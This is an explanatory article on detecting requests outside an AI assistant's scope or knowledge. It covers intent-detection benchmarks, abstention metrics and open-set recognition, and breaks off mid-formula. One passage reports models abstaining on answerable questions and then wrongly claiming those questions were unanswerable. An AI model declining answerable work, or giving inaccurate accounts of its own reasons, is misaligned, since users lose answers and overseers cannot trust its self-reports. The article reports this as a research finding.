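# Teaching AI assistants to recognize requests outside their training

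## What does it mean for a request to fall outside an assistant's training?

An AI assistant is a program that takes requests in ordinary language and answers them or acts on them. Current assistants run on large language models, which are neural networks trained first to predict text from a large part of the internet and then to follow instructions. No assistant can handle every request, and when one fails, it usually produces a fluent but wrong answer with no error message. Researchers worked on an earlier version of this problem before such assistants existed. In out-of-scope intent detection, a chatbot with a fixed set of tasks has to detect requests that match none of them. In open-set recognition, which developed mostly around images, a classifier has to sort inputs into known classes and flag those that belong to none. These methods are difficult to apply to a general assistant, in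 large part because they start from a list of tasks or classes, and a general assistant has no such list.

A bank's chatbot might support 20 tasks, such as reporting a lost card, checking a balance or changing an address. If a customer types, "Can I deduct my home office from my taxes?", a chatbot that works properly finds no matching task and offers a menu or a phone number. There is little room for disagreement about whether the request was out of scope, because anyone can check it against the list. This is why researchers can build test collections such as CLINC150, which contains labelled requests from inside and outside a set of tasks.

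If the same sentence goes to a general assistant, the topic is familiar, because tax law appears throughout its training text. But the answer depends on the country and on whether the customer is self-employed, and the message mentions neither. The rules may also have changed since training ended, and the company that runs the assistant may have told it to avoid tax advice. Each of these puts the request outside what the assistant knows or is allowed to do, but less clearly than it fell outside the chatbot's 20 tasks. *EARS* (2026), a paper on systems of cooperating AI agents, notes that tests of abstention typically fix a task context first and then define what is answerable within it. Without a fixed context, there is no standard for checking whether a request was labeled correctly.

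### Four ways of being outside

The closest problem to the chatbot's arises when an operator, whoever puts the model into a product, limits what it may do. Suppose the bank replaces its chatbot with a general model and instructs it to discuss only accounts and cards, and a customer asks for a lentil soup recipe. The model could write one in seconds, but the bank has told it not to. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. Under the Spec, instructions can come from OpenAI, developers or users, each has a level of authority, and the one with higher authority wins a conflict. The bank's restriction is one such instruction. It works like the chatbot's list, but because it is written in prose, its limits are less exact. It is unclear, for example, whether "accounts and cards" covers the tax on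 savings interest.

A request may also fall outside a model's training because the model lacks the knowledge to answer it. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) calls a request unfamiliar when it resembles the questions the model was trained on but needs concepts beyond the model's knowledge. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention in language models, gives the example of asking for the occupation of Christoph Schlingensief, a German film and theatre director who may appear very little in a model's training data. A model may also lack the skill a request needs. The survey's example is a problem about a spotted star and a hypothetical planet, which a model would probably get wrong. That example was reasonable in 2024, but the strongest models of late 2026 solve far harder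 problems, so this boundary has to be redrawn for each model.

Other requests can't be answered by anyone, at least as worded. "What causes the symptoms?" leaves out the symptoms. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" fits more than one film. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) pairs that question with a version that specifies the 2006 film, which also reveals the answer. A question can also rest on a false premise. The only good reply to "In which year did Jane Austen accept her Nobel Prize?" is that she never did. Some questions are clear and sensible, but nobody knows the answer, such as what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050, another of the survey's examples.

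The line between what a model does not know and what nobody could know is less clear than the examples suggest. Itai and colleagues use "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" to illustrate the limits of a model's knowledge. They chose the title because no such novel exists, so the question rests on a false premise and more training would not supply an author. But a model may be unable to tell an invented novel from a very obscure one.

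Models sometimes mistake answerable questions for unanswerable ones. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) collected questions on which models had chosen an "Unknown" option, then ran them again without that option. Average accuracy was around 66%, where guessing would give 50%. When asked why they had abstained, the models attributed 94.6–100% of cases to the question being objectively unanswerable. The paper's conclusion that the models could answer all along and were merely biased towards "Unknown" seems too strong. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, then *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.66, which makes *k* about a third, and the model may not have known the other two thirds. But all the questions had right answers, so the models were wrong to call them unanswerable whether or not they knew the answers. A model's own account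 of why it abstained is therefore poor evidence of whether a question is unanswerable or the model just can't answer it.

Another kind of gap occurs when the people who wrote a model's behaviour guidelines didn't anticipate a situation. Suppose a widow uploads years of her late husband's text messages and asks an assistant to write to her in his voice every evening. The model has the skill and the material, and no operator has forbidden it. But there may be no settled view of whether it should do this, for how long, and whether it should ever bring the subject up. OpenAI compares its Model Spec to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case, and adds that no training process can cover all the rare situations that appear only at scale. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which describes tests of compliance with the document, says that the Model Spec keeps evolving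 partly because the company finds new cases that need specifying.

More knowledge would not settle the widow's request. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, calls for good judgment in situations instructions do not explicitly address, combined with faithfulness to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the new version's description of how these demands conflict: a model that follows instructions only literally fails people in the cases they did not foresee, while one that "privately decides" what they really want substitutes its own judgment for theirs.

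### Strange wording and hard questions

Requests of these kinds mostly don't look odd, so software can't reliably catch them by flagging odd requests. "What causes the symptoms?" uses only common words, but it leaves out which symptoms are meant. Itai and colleagues designed their test questions to look ordinary too. They kept the frame "Who wrote the novel …?" and changed only the title, so the question has an answer for *Pride and Prejudice* but not for *Starlight Reverie*. An unusual request can also be easy for an assistant. Probably nobody has ever written a sonnet in which a heron audits the accounts of a ferry company, but a current assistant can produce one at once.

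A request outside an assistant's training is called "out-of-distribution", meaning that it comes from a different source or population than the training data. For a program trained to read chest X-rays from one hospital, a photograph of a dog is clearly out-of-distribution, and an X-ray from another hospital's machine may be. For a model trained on much of the internet, it is hard to say what a different population would be. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, lists shifts in language, subject and task, as well as words that change meaning over time, as when a term of abuse becomes slang for something good. Because a request can differ from the training data in some of these ways and not others, there is no single distance to measure. For example, a request to summarize an Icelandic property deed might be far from the training data in language and subject but routine as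 a task.

In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this difficulty and get around it by using a small model whose training data has clear limits. They trained the model, which has 25 million parameters, from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories with essentially no typos, so a misspelled word is out-of-distribution for it. They then tested full-sized models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, with the same kind of typo added. With typos in 5% of the words, the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, fell from 66.7% to 51.01%. The score of GPT-5-thinking-nano, which reasons at length before it answers, fell from 91.26% to 86.45%, although most of its reasoning traces suggested that it had spotted the errors.

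So odd wording does lower accuracy, and by a lot for the weaker model. These typos may not count as out-of-distribution for the full-sized models, though, since the internet is full of typos. GPT-5-thinking-nano still got more than six questions in seven right, so unusual-looking input is a weak reason for it to decline to answer.

A modern assistant also has more than one training distribution. Pretraining uses a very broad body of text and supplies most of the model's knowledge. Fine-tuning then uses a narrower set of instructions and responses to shape how the model replies. According to Kang and colleagues, a model tends to give a plausible falsehood when a request falls outside its pretraining data, and nonsense when it falls outside its fine-tuning data. A normally worded request for the biography of a little-known person is well within the fine-tuning data but asks for facts that pretraining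 didn't teach, so the model is likely to write a fluent and partly invented life story.

Kang and colleagues score a request's unfamiliarity by how well the model answers it, rather than by how far it lies from either body of text. For trivia questions, they showed the pretrained model a few worked examples, sampled 12 answers to each question and counted the wrong ones. This avoids having to define "outside", but it requires an answer key, which an assistant in use does not have.

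### What an assistant can do besides answer

The assistant can respond to the home-office question in several ways. It can answer outright, or answer with a caveat, for instance that the deduction is common for the self-employed but the customer should check this year's rules. It can clarify, which means asking for missing information before answering, such as the customer's country and whether they are employed or self-employed. It can abstain, which means withholding a definite answer because its answer is likely to be wrong or nobody can determine the answer. It can also defer, which means passing the decision to another model or person likely to do better, such as a tax adviser.

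The assistant can also escalate by stopping and handing the matter to a person with the authority to decide it. Suppose it is filling in a customer's tax return and notices that last year's return claimed a deduction the customer had no right to. A better tax model wouldn't help, because the customer has to decide what to do.

In practice these responses overlap. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models abstain when they should, counts both "I don't know" and pointing out a flaw in the question as abstaining. Wen and colleagues classify a reply as partial abstention if it declines to answer but then offers a guess.

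Refusal differs from abstention, even when the wording of the response is nearly the same. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, describe a safety refusal as declining a harmful or disallowed request even when the model is capable of complying, and abstention as declining because the model lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer. For example, a model may know how locks work and still decline to write a tutorial on picking a front-door lock, one of the harmful requests in Itai and colleagues' examples. A practical test is whether more information or a better model would change the response. Either should turn an abstention into an answer but leave a refusal unchanged. By that test, the bank's assistant is refusing when it declines to give a soup recipe, though the reason is policy rather than harm.

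Wen and colleagues instead define abstention as refusing to answer a query for any reason, and they sort the reasons into three perspectives. The query may be ambiguous, incomplete or beyond what anyone could know; the model may not be confident enough; or answering may conflict with human values such as safety, privacy and fairness. They express this as a function that uses three scores, each from 0 to 1. For a request *x* and a candidate response *y*, *a*(*x*) scores how answerable the request is, *c*(*x*, *y*) how confident the model is in the response, and *h*(*x*, *y*) how well the two fit human values. The system abstains completely if any score is 0 and answers if all are 1. Otherwise, a further function, *M*, which the system's designer has to choose, combines the three scores.

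Nearly every real request falls in between, so the result nearly always depends on *M*. The survey suggests weighted averages, logical rules or custom thresholds, which behave very differently. Under a plain average, a perfectly clear question with a fully confident answer scores 0.7 even if its values score is 0.1, which few people would want from a safety rule. This is one reason to keep refusal separate from abstention. The scheme works well for sorting a large literature, but the soup recipe fits none of its three perspectives, and the widow's request fits "human values" only after someone has worked out what those values imply for it.

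### Measuring how well a system abstains

To abstain selectively, a system must estimate how likely each answer is to be right. As an invented example, suppose an assistant answers ten questions and gives each answer a confidence, which is its stated probability that the answer is correct.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 98% | 95% | 92% | 90% | 85% | 75% | 70% | 65% | 60% | 50% |
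| Right? | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |

Coverage is the share of requests that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If the assistant answers everything, coverage is 100% and selective risk is 40%. If it answers only when its confidence is at least 80%, it gives five answers, one of them wrong, so coverage drops to 50% and selective risk to 20%. If the threshold is 91%, it gives three answers and selective risk falls to zero. Wen and colleagues use "reliable accuracy", which is 1 minus selective risk. They count abstaining as the only correct response to a question that nobody can answer, so if question 4 rested on a false premise, any direct answer to it would be an error.

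Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A calibrated system is right 80% of the time on the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. The assistant in the table is overconfident. Its average confidence is 78% and it gets 60% right. The trouble is worse lower down: the first five answers average 92% confidence and 80% correct, the last five 64% and 40%. (Ten answers are far too few to establish any of this for a real system.)

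Discrimination is how well confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' actual values. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. For example, six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. If the right answer has the higher confidence in 20 of them and there are no ties, the AUROC is 20/24, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is chance.

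A system can do well on one of these properties and badly on the other. Halving every confidence in the table leaves the ranking unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.83, but the assistant is now far too underconfident, with an average confidence of 39%. Giving all ten answers a confidence of 60% makes the calibration perfect, but the AUROC falls to 0.5 (ties count as half) and the scores can't be used to choose which questions to skip. AUROC also works for detectors that don't use the answer. For a chatbot that must detect out-of-scope requests, it is the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-scope request gets a higher "outside" score than a randomly chosen supported one.

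## How do narrow chatbots detect requests they do not support?

A narrow chatbot first identifies which of its tasks a user is requesting. Researchers call each task an intent and this step intent classification. Developers collect example messages for every intent, such as "I can't find my debit card" for reporting a lost card, and train a classifier on them. For each new message, the classifier assigns every intent a probability. These probabilities add up to 1, and the chatbot carries out the most probable intent.

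One intent always comes out highest, even when none of them fits. If a customer asks the bank's chatbot for a lentil soup recipe, the classifier still divides its probability among the 20 banking tasks, and changing an address might win with 0.3. Developers therefore have to add a way of answering "none of these", and there are three basic ways to do it:

- **An extra class.** The developer collects out-of-scope messages, labels them "none of these", and trains the classifier on 21 classes instead of 20.
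- **A threshold.** The classifier stays as it is, but the chatbot rejects any message whose highest probability (the "maximum softmax probability") is below a cut-off.
- **A separate classifier placed first.** This one decides only whether a message is in or out of scope, and passes the messages it accepts to the intent classifier.

### CLINC150

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC150 to compare these schemes. Of its 23,700 requests, 22,500 belong to 150 intents in ten domains, including banking, travel, cooking and small talk, and 1,200 are out of scope. Each intent has 100 requests for training, 20 for tuning and 30 for testing.

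Paid crowd workers wrote the requests. For the out-of-scope set, the researchers first kept requests that workers had written for one of the 150 intents but that matched none of them. They then gave workers prompts based on topics from Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, and took at most four requests from any one prompt to keep the set varied. The results look like ordinary requests to an assistant, such as "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom". Earlier experiments had often taken their out-of-scope requests from an unrelated collection, which made them easier to spot.

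Only about 69% of the requests that workers wrote for out-of-scope prompts were actually out of scope. The rest matched one of the 150 supported intents, which is easy to do by accident. For example, someone who asks whether three-day-old rice is safe to eat has made a food-expiration request. The workers could hardly keep all 150 intents in mind, so people who knew the list well had to check every request.

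The best classifier was BERT, an early language model that Google released in 2018. With the extra class, it assigned 96.9% of supported requests to the right intent, but its recall, the share of out-of-scope requests it flagged, was only 40.3%. So about 600 of the 1,000 out-of-scope test requests would have triggered a task the user had not asked for. With a threshold, BERT's recall rose to 52.3%, and its accuracy on supported requests was 96.2%. Larson and colleagues focused on recall because a false alarm only triggers a fallback reply, which asks the user to try again or explains what the chatbot can do.

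Raising the number of out-of-scope training examples from 100 to 250 increased BERT's recall with the extra class from 40.3% to 59.2%. The best system, a chatbot-building platform called Rasa, reached 66.0%.

The separate classifier did worse than the extra class on the same 250 examples. In one version, Larson and colleagues cut the supported training requests to 1,000 so they would not swamp the out-of-scope ones, and BERT's recall was 46.5%. In another, they kept all the supported requests and added 14,750 Wikipedia sentences to the out-of-scope examples. They concluded that the extra sentences appeared to help, which was true for the three weakest classifiers they tested, but BERT's recall fell to 40.4% and the other strong classifier's fell from 52.8% to 32.4%. A likely reason is that Wikipedia sentences don't sound like requests, so a classifier can learn to tell the two styles apart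 without learning which requests are supported.

### Drawing a boundary around each task

Because good out-of-scope examples are hard to collect, many later methods try to learn the limits of each task mainly from supported requests. They use a sentence encoder, a model that turns a request into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Each embedding is a point in space, and requests with similar meanings get nearby points, so requests for one intent tend to form clusters. A boundary-learning method draws a border around the clusters and rejects any request that falls outside all of them.

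Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method*, use a small encoder with 22 million parameters. They split each intent's examples into two clusters, since people can phrase the same request in quite different ways. Each cluster gets a radius

*r* = *μ* + *λσ*,

where *μ* is the average distance of its examples from the centre, *σ* is the standard deviation of those distances, and *λ* sets how generous the border is. For a new request, the method divides its distance from each centre by that cluster's radius and takes the smallest result. If this is at most 1, the request is inside some cluster and goes on to the intent classifier. Suppose a cluster has *μ* = 2.0 and *σ* = 0.4, with *λ* = 0.5. Its radius is 2.2, so a request at distance 2.5 scores 1.14 and the method rejects it, unless it falls inside another cluster. This is the separate-classifier scheme with almost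 no need for outside examples, although the researchers did use some to choose *λ*.

Researchers usually test these methods by hiding some of a collection's intents from the system and treating requests for them as out of scope. They report F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flagged requests that were out of scope). On CLINC150, Xu and colleagues report an out-of-scope F1 of 95.0% when the system supports a quarter of the intents and 87.1% when it supports three quarters. DA-ADB, a boundary method from 2023, scores 93.2% and 86.0%, respectively.

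Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to overlap in meaning, which grows as a system supports more tasks. Part of the drop may be arithmetic, because F1 depends on the share of test requests that are out of scope. A detector that always catches 90% of out-of-scope requests and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones has an F1 of 93% when three quarters of the test requests are out of scope. When only a quarter are, its F1 is 82%, even though the detector is no worse, because false alarms make up a larger share of what it flags.

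The new method is also weak at the chatbot's main job, classifying supported requests. When three quarters of the intents are supported, its average F1 on those intents is 66.3%, compared with 88.4% for DA-ADB. Xu and colleagues reasonably reply that a developer can keep their first stage and replace the intent classifier that follows it, but the developer would then have to test the combination.

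In *DROID*, Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025) create synthetic examples of unsupported requests. They compute a randomly weighted average of the embeddings of two requests with different intents and label the resulting point "none of these". They add general questions from a reading-comprehension collection, train an extra class on both, and also apply a threshold of 0.7. With three quarters of CLINC150's intents supported, they report an F1 of 92.5% on out-of-scope requests and 93.2% on supported ones.

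These would be excellent results, but the comparison with other methods is shaky. Rashwan and colleagues state that they tuned the threshold on supported requests alone, but also describe a tuning set that contains unsupported ones. Both papers also give the same CLINC150 scores for DA-ADB, to two decimal places, although they split the dataset differently. The scores probably come from an earlier benchmark rather than from new runs, so a lead of a point or two is weak evidence that one method is better.

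### Language models as detectors

A developer can use a large language model to detect unsupported requests without special training, by listing the supported intents in the prompt and asking the model to name one or answer "unknown". Wang, He and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond the Known* with a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and it did badly. On Banking77, a collection of bank customers' requests covering 77 intents, ChatGPT caught 22.2% of out-of-scope requests when half the intents were listed. UniNL, a smaller model trained for the purpose, caught 78.2%.

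ChatGPT caught fewer out-of-scope requests when the prompt listed more intents. Without examples in the prompt, it caught 72.6% with five intents but 31.9% with 40. In one CLINC150 test, it made up an intent that wasn't on the list in about 8.5% of cases. For example, it labeled a question about the number of primes below 100 as "math".

Sali and Toraman (2025), in *Navigating the Unknown*, repeated the exercise with GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model from 2024. They presented each intent as a tool the model could call, added a tool named "fallback", and required the model to call a tool every time. With half of Banking77's intents supported, and given only their names, GPT-4o caught 66.0% of out-of-scope requests. Longer lists of intents still reduced recall, though by less. On CLINC150, recall fell from 87.4% with 37 intents to 78.7% with 112.

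Giving GPT-4o a narrower task improved the results. A small classifier picked the most likely intent, and GPT-4o only had to confirm or reject that choice after reading examples of the intent. With 112 intents, recall was 94.9%. The wording of the prompt also mattered. On Banking77, switching from a neutral prompt to a more sceptical one raised detection of out-of-scope requests from 62.7% to 84.0%, but lowered F1 on supported intents from 93.0% to 89.7%. A developer can therefore adjust the wording much as they would adjust a threshold in an older system, but less precisely, because wording has no numerical setting.

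*Prompting for the Unknown* (Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt, 2026) found a similar trade-off with four open-weight models. The implicit prompt asks which class a message belongs to and allows "unknown" as an answer. The explicit prompt asks whether the message is an outlier. The implicit prompt had higher precision but lower recall than the explicit one.

Grote and colleagues also compared the language models' mistakes with those of conventional classifiers, using a majority vote within each group. On requests from unknown classes, the language models were right 42% of the time and the classifiers 38%, but often on different requests, and at least one group was right on about 61%. A chatbot that rejected a message whenever either group did would catch many more out-of-scope requests, but it would also wrongly reject more requests that it supports. The researchers did not test such a combination.

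All these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the scores probably understate what a current model could do.

### Requests close to a supported task

GPT-4o did much better on CLINC150 than on Banking77. With half the intents supported and the same neutral prompt, it caught 96.8% of out-of-scope requests on CLINC150 and 62.7% on Banking77. CLINC150 covers ten domains, but everything in Banking77 is about banking, so its out-of-scope requests closely resemble its supported ones. (Sali and Toraman also suspect that labelling errors in Banking77 are partly to blame.)

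Qian, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense*, describe the same difficulty on IBM's platform for building chatbots, which has more than 10,000 business customers. They distinguish out-of-scope requests in the chatbot's own domain from those in other domains, here called near and far. For example, if a shop's chatbot can sell phones but can't answer questions about new models, "What is the latest model of galaxy s series?" is near, while a sentence about galaxies of gas and stars is far.

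A near request shares its words and subject with a supported task, so its embedding can fall inside that task's cluster and the classifier may give the task a high probability. The line between them often depends on which tasks the company built rather than on a large difference in meaning. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a customer asks whether a top-up has been cancelled, which was not on the list of supported intents. ChatGPT assigned the question to the intent about charges for topping up by bank transfer.

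Overlap between supported tasks can cause the opposite error, in which the chatbot rejects a request it supports. If a chatbot has one intent for retirement accounts and another for reaching a human agent, "I need to talk to an agent about my retirement account" fits both. The classifier may give each intent a probability of about 0.45, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject the request.

Qian and colleagues compared the three basic schemes with one of their own on eight public collections. The last column shows results for one of these collections, HINT3, which contains messages to three live chatbots, one that sells mattresses, one that sells fitness supplements and one that runs online games.

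| Scheme | Supported requests handled correctly | Out-of-scope requests caught | Caught on HINT3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | 90.4% | 64.8% | 41.2% |
| Threshold | 85.9% | 65.2% | 43.7% |
| Separate classifier | 86.9% | 74.2% | 38.4% |
| IBM's discounting | 86.4% | 79.3% | 54.9% |

IBM's scheme lowers the intent classifier's confidence according to how far the request is from its nearest training example. If the classifier is 90% confident but the distance is 0.8, the chatbot multiplies 0.9 by 1 − 0.8 and gets 0.18. Because 0.18 is below the platform's default threshold of 0.2, the chatbot treats the request as out of scope. Distances below 0.5 use a different formula, so that confidence drops less for familiar requests.

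The extra class caught 92.8% of near requests but only 32.7% of far ones, which seems to contradict the idea that near requests are the hardest. This is probably because the researchers removed certain intents from each collection and used requests for those intents as out-of-scope examples in both training and testing. In a collection of programmers' questions, for example, all the out-of-scope ones were about Python. A classifier can learn "Python" as one more topic without learning to recognize out-of-scope requests in general. Near requests are hardest for a detector trained without examples of their kind, as is usually the case when customers ask for things the developers didn't think of. IBM's own method was more even, catching 80.8% of near requests and 71.4% of far ones.

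The platform's time limits also rule out many methods. The detector has to train within a minute because customers redesign their chatbots by trial and error. It must also make a prediction for each message within 10 milliseconds.

### A language model for the doubtful cases

Large language models are too slow for a limit like that, so some developers use them only for messages that a small classifier cannot classify with confidence. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built around a chatbot that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day.

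A small classifier related to BERT first picks the message's intent. The system then computes an uncertainty score by trying to reconstruct the message's embedding from reference patterns learned from the training data. A message unlike the training data is hard to reconstruct and gets a high score. If the score is above a set limit, the system sends the message to the language model Llama 3.1 8B, with descriptions of the classifier's three most likely intents. The language model chooses one of them or labels the message out of scope.

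The researchers taught the language model when to reject all three candidate intents without using any out-of-scope requests, and five requests per intent were enough. Any supported request becomes an out-of-scope example when its own intent is left off the list of candidates. For example, if the candidates for "I can't find my debit card" include reporting a lost card, that is the right answer. In another training example, the candidates for the same message might be checking a balance, changing an address and ordering a chequebook, so the right answer is "out of scope".

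The training examples are easier than the real cases because their wrong candidates are drawn at random, so most have nothing to do with the message. In use, the language model receives the three intents that the classifier rated most plausible. The training still raised out-of-scope recall from 40.3% to 69.8% on 6,492 real messages to the company's chatbot, with every message going to the language model. Precision hardly changed, at 50.8%, so about half of the messages the system flagged were ones it supported.

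On HINT3, Zaera and colleagues' system had an average F1 of 0.761 over all intents, compared with 0.752 for the best earlier method, from *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (Arora, Jain and Merugu, 2024). On the online-gaming chatbot, where about 68% of test messages were out of scope, the earlier method caught 95.0% of out-of-scope messages but got only 41.1% of supported requests right. Zaera and colleagues' system caught 74.8% of out-of-scope messages and got 55.7% of supported requests right.

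The share of messages sent to the language model is adjustable. With the least routing, 70% of out-of-scope messages to the supplement seller's chatbot reached the language model. The system could not detect the other 30%, because the small classifier can only name supported tasks. With the most routing tested, 96% reached the language model. Sending every message cost more and gave a slightly lower average F1 (0.757) than that setting.

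Zaera and colleagues do not report running times or prices. In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025) timed a similar design on conversations with a hospital's receptionist robot. BERT took 0.065 seconds per message, Llama-3 70B took 4.04, and a system that used Llama only for uncertain messages averaged 2.24. A model the size of Zaera and colleagues' would be faster, but 2.24 seconds is more than 200 times IBM's limit. The combined system was also worse at detecting out-of-scope messages, with an F1 of 12.1% compared with 40.7% for BERT alone, because Llama rarely classified anything as out of scope. Replacing Llama with a version of DeepSeek-R1 raised the combined system's F1 to 45.0%.

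### When an operator sets the scope

Intent detection depends on having a finite list of tasks, a fallback reply that does little harm, and examples of requests outside the list. A general assistant with no restrictions has none of these in the same form. But operators often restrict an assistant with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. If a bank's system prompt limits the assistant to accounts and cards, the assistant regains some of a narrow chatbot's advantages.

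Telling a language model to handle only "accounts and cards" does not fully restore the list of supported tasks. Sali and Toraman's tools are the closest match among these experiments, since the prompt states what the model supports and the model has a "fallback" for everything else. But each tool is a separate, named task, while "accounts and cards" is a looser description. A bank that wants a testable restriction could list the tasks it has in mind, though it might exclude reasonable requests that it forgot.

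When a customer asks a banking chatbot for a recipe, it can give a fallback reply such as "I can only help with accounts and cards." This tells the customer what to expect and suggests looking elsewhere for the recipe. The fallback costs more when it leads to a human agent, and IBM's customers judge their chatbots partly by how many conversations the chatbots finish without one. An unrestricted assistant has no such limits to describe, and if it wrongly declines a request, the user misses an answer it could have given.

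The bank's staff can also collect examples of requests the chatbot doesn't support. Requests about mortgages and insurance are more useful than requests about recipes because they are closer to what the chatbot does support. Staff could also adapt Zaera and colleagues' method by taking a request that the system prompt allows, deleting the permission from the prompt, and training the model to decline the same request. These examples stay valid when the bank switches to a better model because they depend on what the bank permits, whereas examples of what a model doesn't know can become outdated.

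Scope detection doesn't help with requests that the bank allows but the model can't answer. Even a perfect scope detector would let through "What interest will my savings account pay next March?" because it is about accounts, but perhaps nobody knows the rate yet.

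## Can a model detect that an input is unlike anything it was trained on?

A scope detector requires someone to decide which requests a chatbot supports. If nobody has, a developer can instead try to detect inputs unlike the training data, in the hope that these are the ones the model will get wrong. Researchers in open-set recognition developed methods for doing this with images, and others have since adapted them to text. These methods are often good at detecting new inputs, but much worse at predicting whether the model will handle them badly.

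### Why every input ends up in some class

In 2013, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues gave the problem its first formal definition in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. In one of their examples, a program learns to recognize dogs from pictures of dogs, frogs and birds. It converts each picture into a list of numbers, which represents a point in space, and training finds a flat boundary with the dogs on one side and the frogs and birds on the other. The program then labels anything on the dogs' side "dog", however far it is from every dog in the training data. A raccoon falls on that side, so it gets the same label. Adding more counterexamples helps only to a limited extent, because the things that are not dogs have little in common.

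Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from any training example open space. Their open-space risk is the share of the region labelled "dog" that lies in open space:

*Rₒ*(*f*) = ∫ₒ *f*(*x*) d*x* / ∫ₛ *f*(*x*) d*x*

Here *f*(*x*) is 1 where the program answers "dog" and 0 elsewhere, *O* is the open space, and *S* is a large ball that contains both the open space and the training dogs. Suppose the space is two-dimensional, and *S* is a disc of radius 10 with the boundary running through its centre. The training dogs fill a circle of radius 2 that just touches the boundary. The program labels half the disc "dog", an area of 157. The training dogs occupy 12.6 of that area, so the open-space risk is 0.92.

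The paper's remedy is a second boundary, parallel to the first, on the far side of the dogs. In the example, this leaves a strip with an area of 78 and lowers the risk to 0.84. A closed border, such as a circle of radius 2.5 around the dogs, would lower the risk further, to 0.36. Boundary-learning methods for chatbots draw similar borders around clusters of requests. But a smaller region also makes the program more likely to reject a real dog it has not encountered before. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as minimizing a sum, *Rₒ*(*f*) + *λR*ₑ(*f*), where *R*ₑ is the error on the training data and *λ* sets how much that error counts.

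Neural networks have the same problem in a different form. The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each known class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

*pⱼ* = exp(*zⱼ*) / Σₖ exp(*zₖ*)

The sum in the denominator includes only the known classes, so a network trained on cats and trucks in effect estimates how likely a picture is to show a cat, assuming it shows either a cat or a truck. That assumption is false for a photograph of a teapot, but the network still calculates a probability for each class.

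### Scores for detecting new inputs

Most detectors compute a score from the trained network's outputs or internal values, without changing the network, and flag any input whose score is on the wrong side of a cut-off. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, max *pⱼ*, which developers also compare with a threshold in chatbots. A similar score is the maximum logit, max *zⱼ*.

The maximum softmax probability and the maximum logit can disagree about whether an input is unfamiliar. Suppose a two-class network produces logits of 9 and 4 for one picture, and 2 and −3 for another. Softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, which is 5 in both cases, so both pictures get a top probability of 1/(1 + exp(−5)), or about 0.993. Their maximum logits are 9 and 2. If unfamiliar pictures tend to produce low logits for every class, the maximum logit will flag the second picture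 as unfamiliar, but the softmax probability will not.

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, explain why unfamiliar pictures might do this. The logit for class *j* is the product *wⱼ* · Φ(*x*), where Φ(*x*) is the list of features the network computes from the picture and *wⱼ* is the class's list of weights. Training makes the features of clear examples larger, because that raises the probability of the right class, and keeps the features of confusing examples smaller. Pictures of unknown classes tend to produce small features too. In their tests, the overall size of Φ(*x*) was a surprisingly good detector by itself. Softmax keeps some of this information, since halving the first picture's logits to 4.5 and 2 would lower its top probability to 0.924.

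Distance-based scores use the features directly. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a picture's features are from the average features of the nearest class, relative to how much features normally vary:

*d*²(*x*) = minₖ (Φ(*x*) − *μₖ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (Φ(*x*) − *μₖ*)

Here *μₖ* is the average for class *k*, and Σ is now a covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary in each direction and how they vary together. If the features typically vary by 3 units in one direction and by 1 in another, a picture 3 units from the average has a squared distance of 1 if it lies in the first direction and 9 if it lies in the second.

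Bendale and Boult (2016), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, combined logits and distances in a method called OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" class without training on unknown examples. For each known class, OpenMax averages the logits of the training images that the network classified correctly and measures each image's distance from that average. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a standard tool for modelling extreme values, to the largest distances (the 20 largest, in their experiments). The fitted distribution converts a new image's distance into a probability *wⱼ* that the image is an outlier for class *j*.

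OpenMax uses these probabilities to move part of each leading class's logit to the unknown class:

*ẑⱼ* = *zⱼ*(1 − *rⱼwⱼ*), and *ẑ*₀ = Σⱼ *zⱼrⱼwⱼ*

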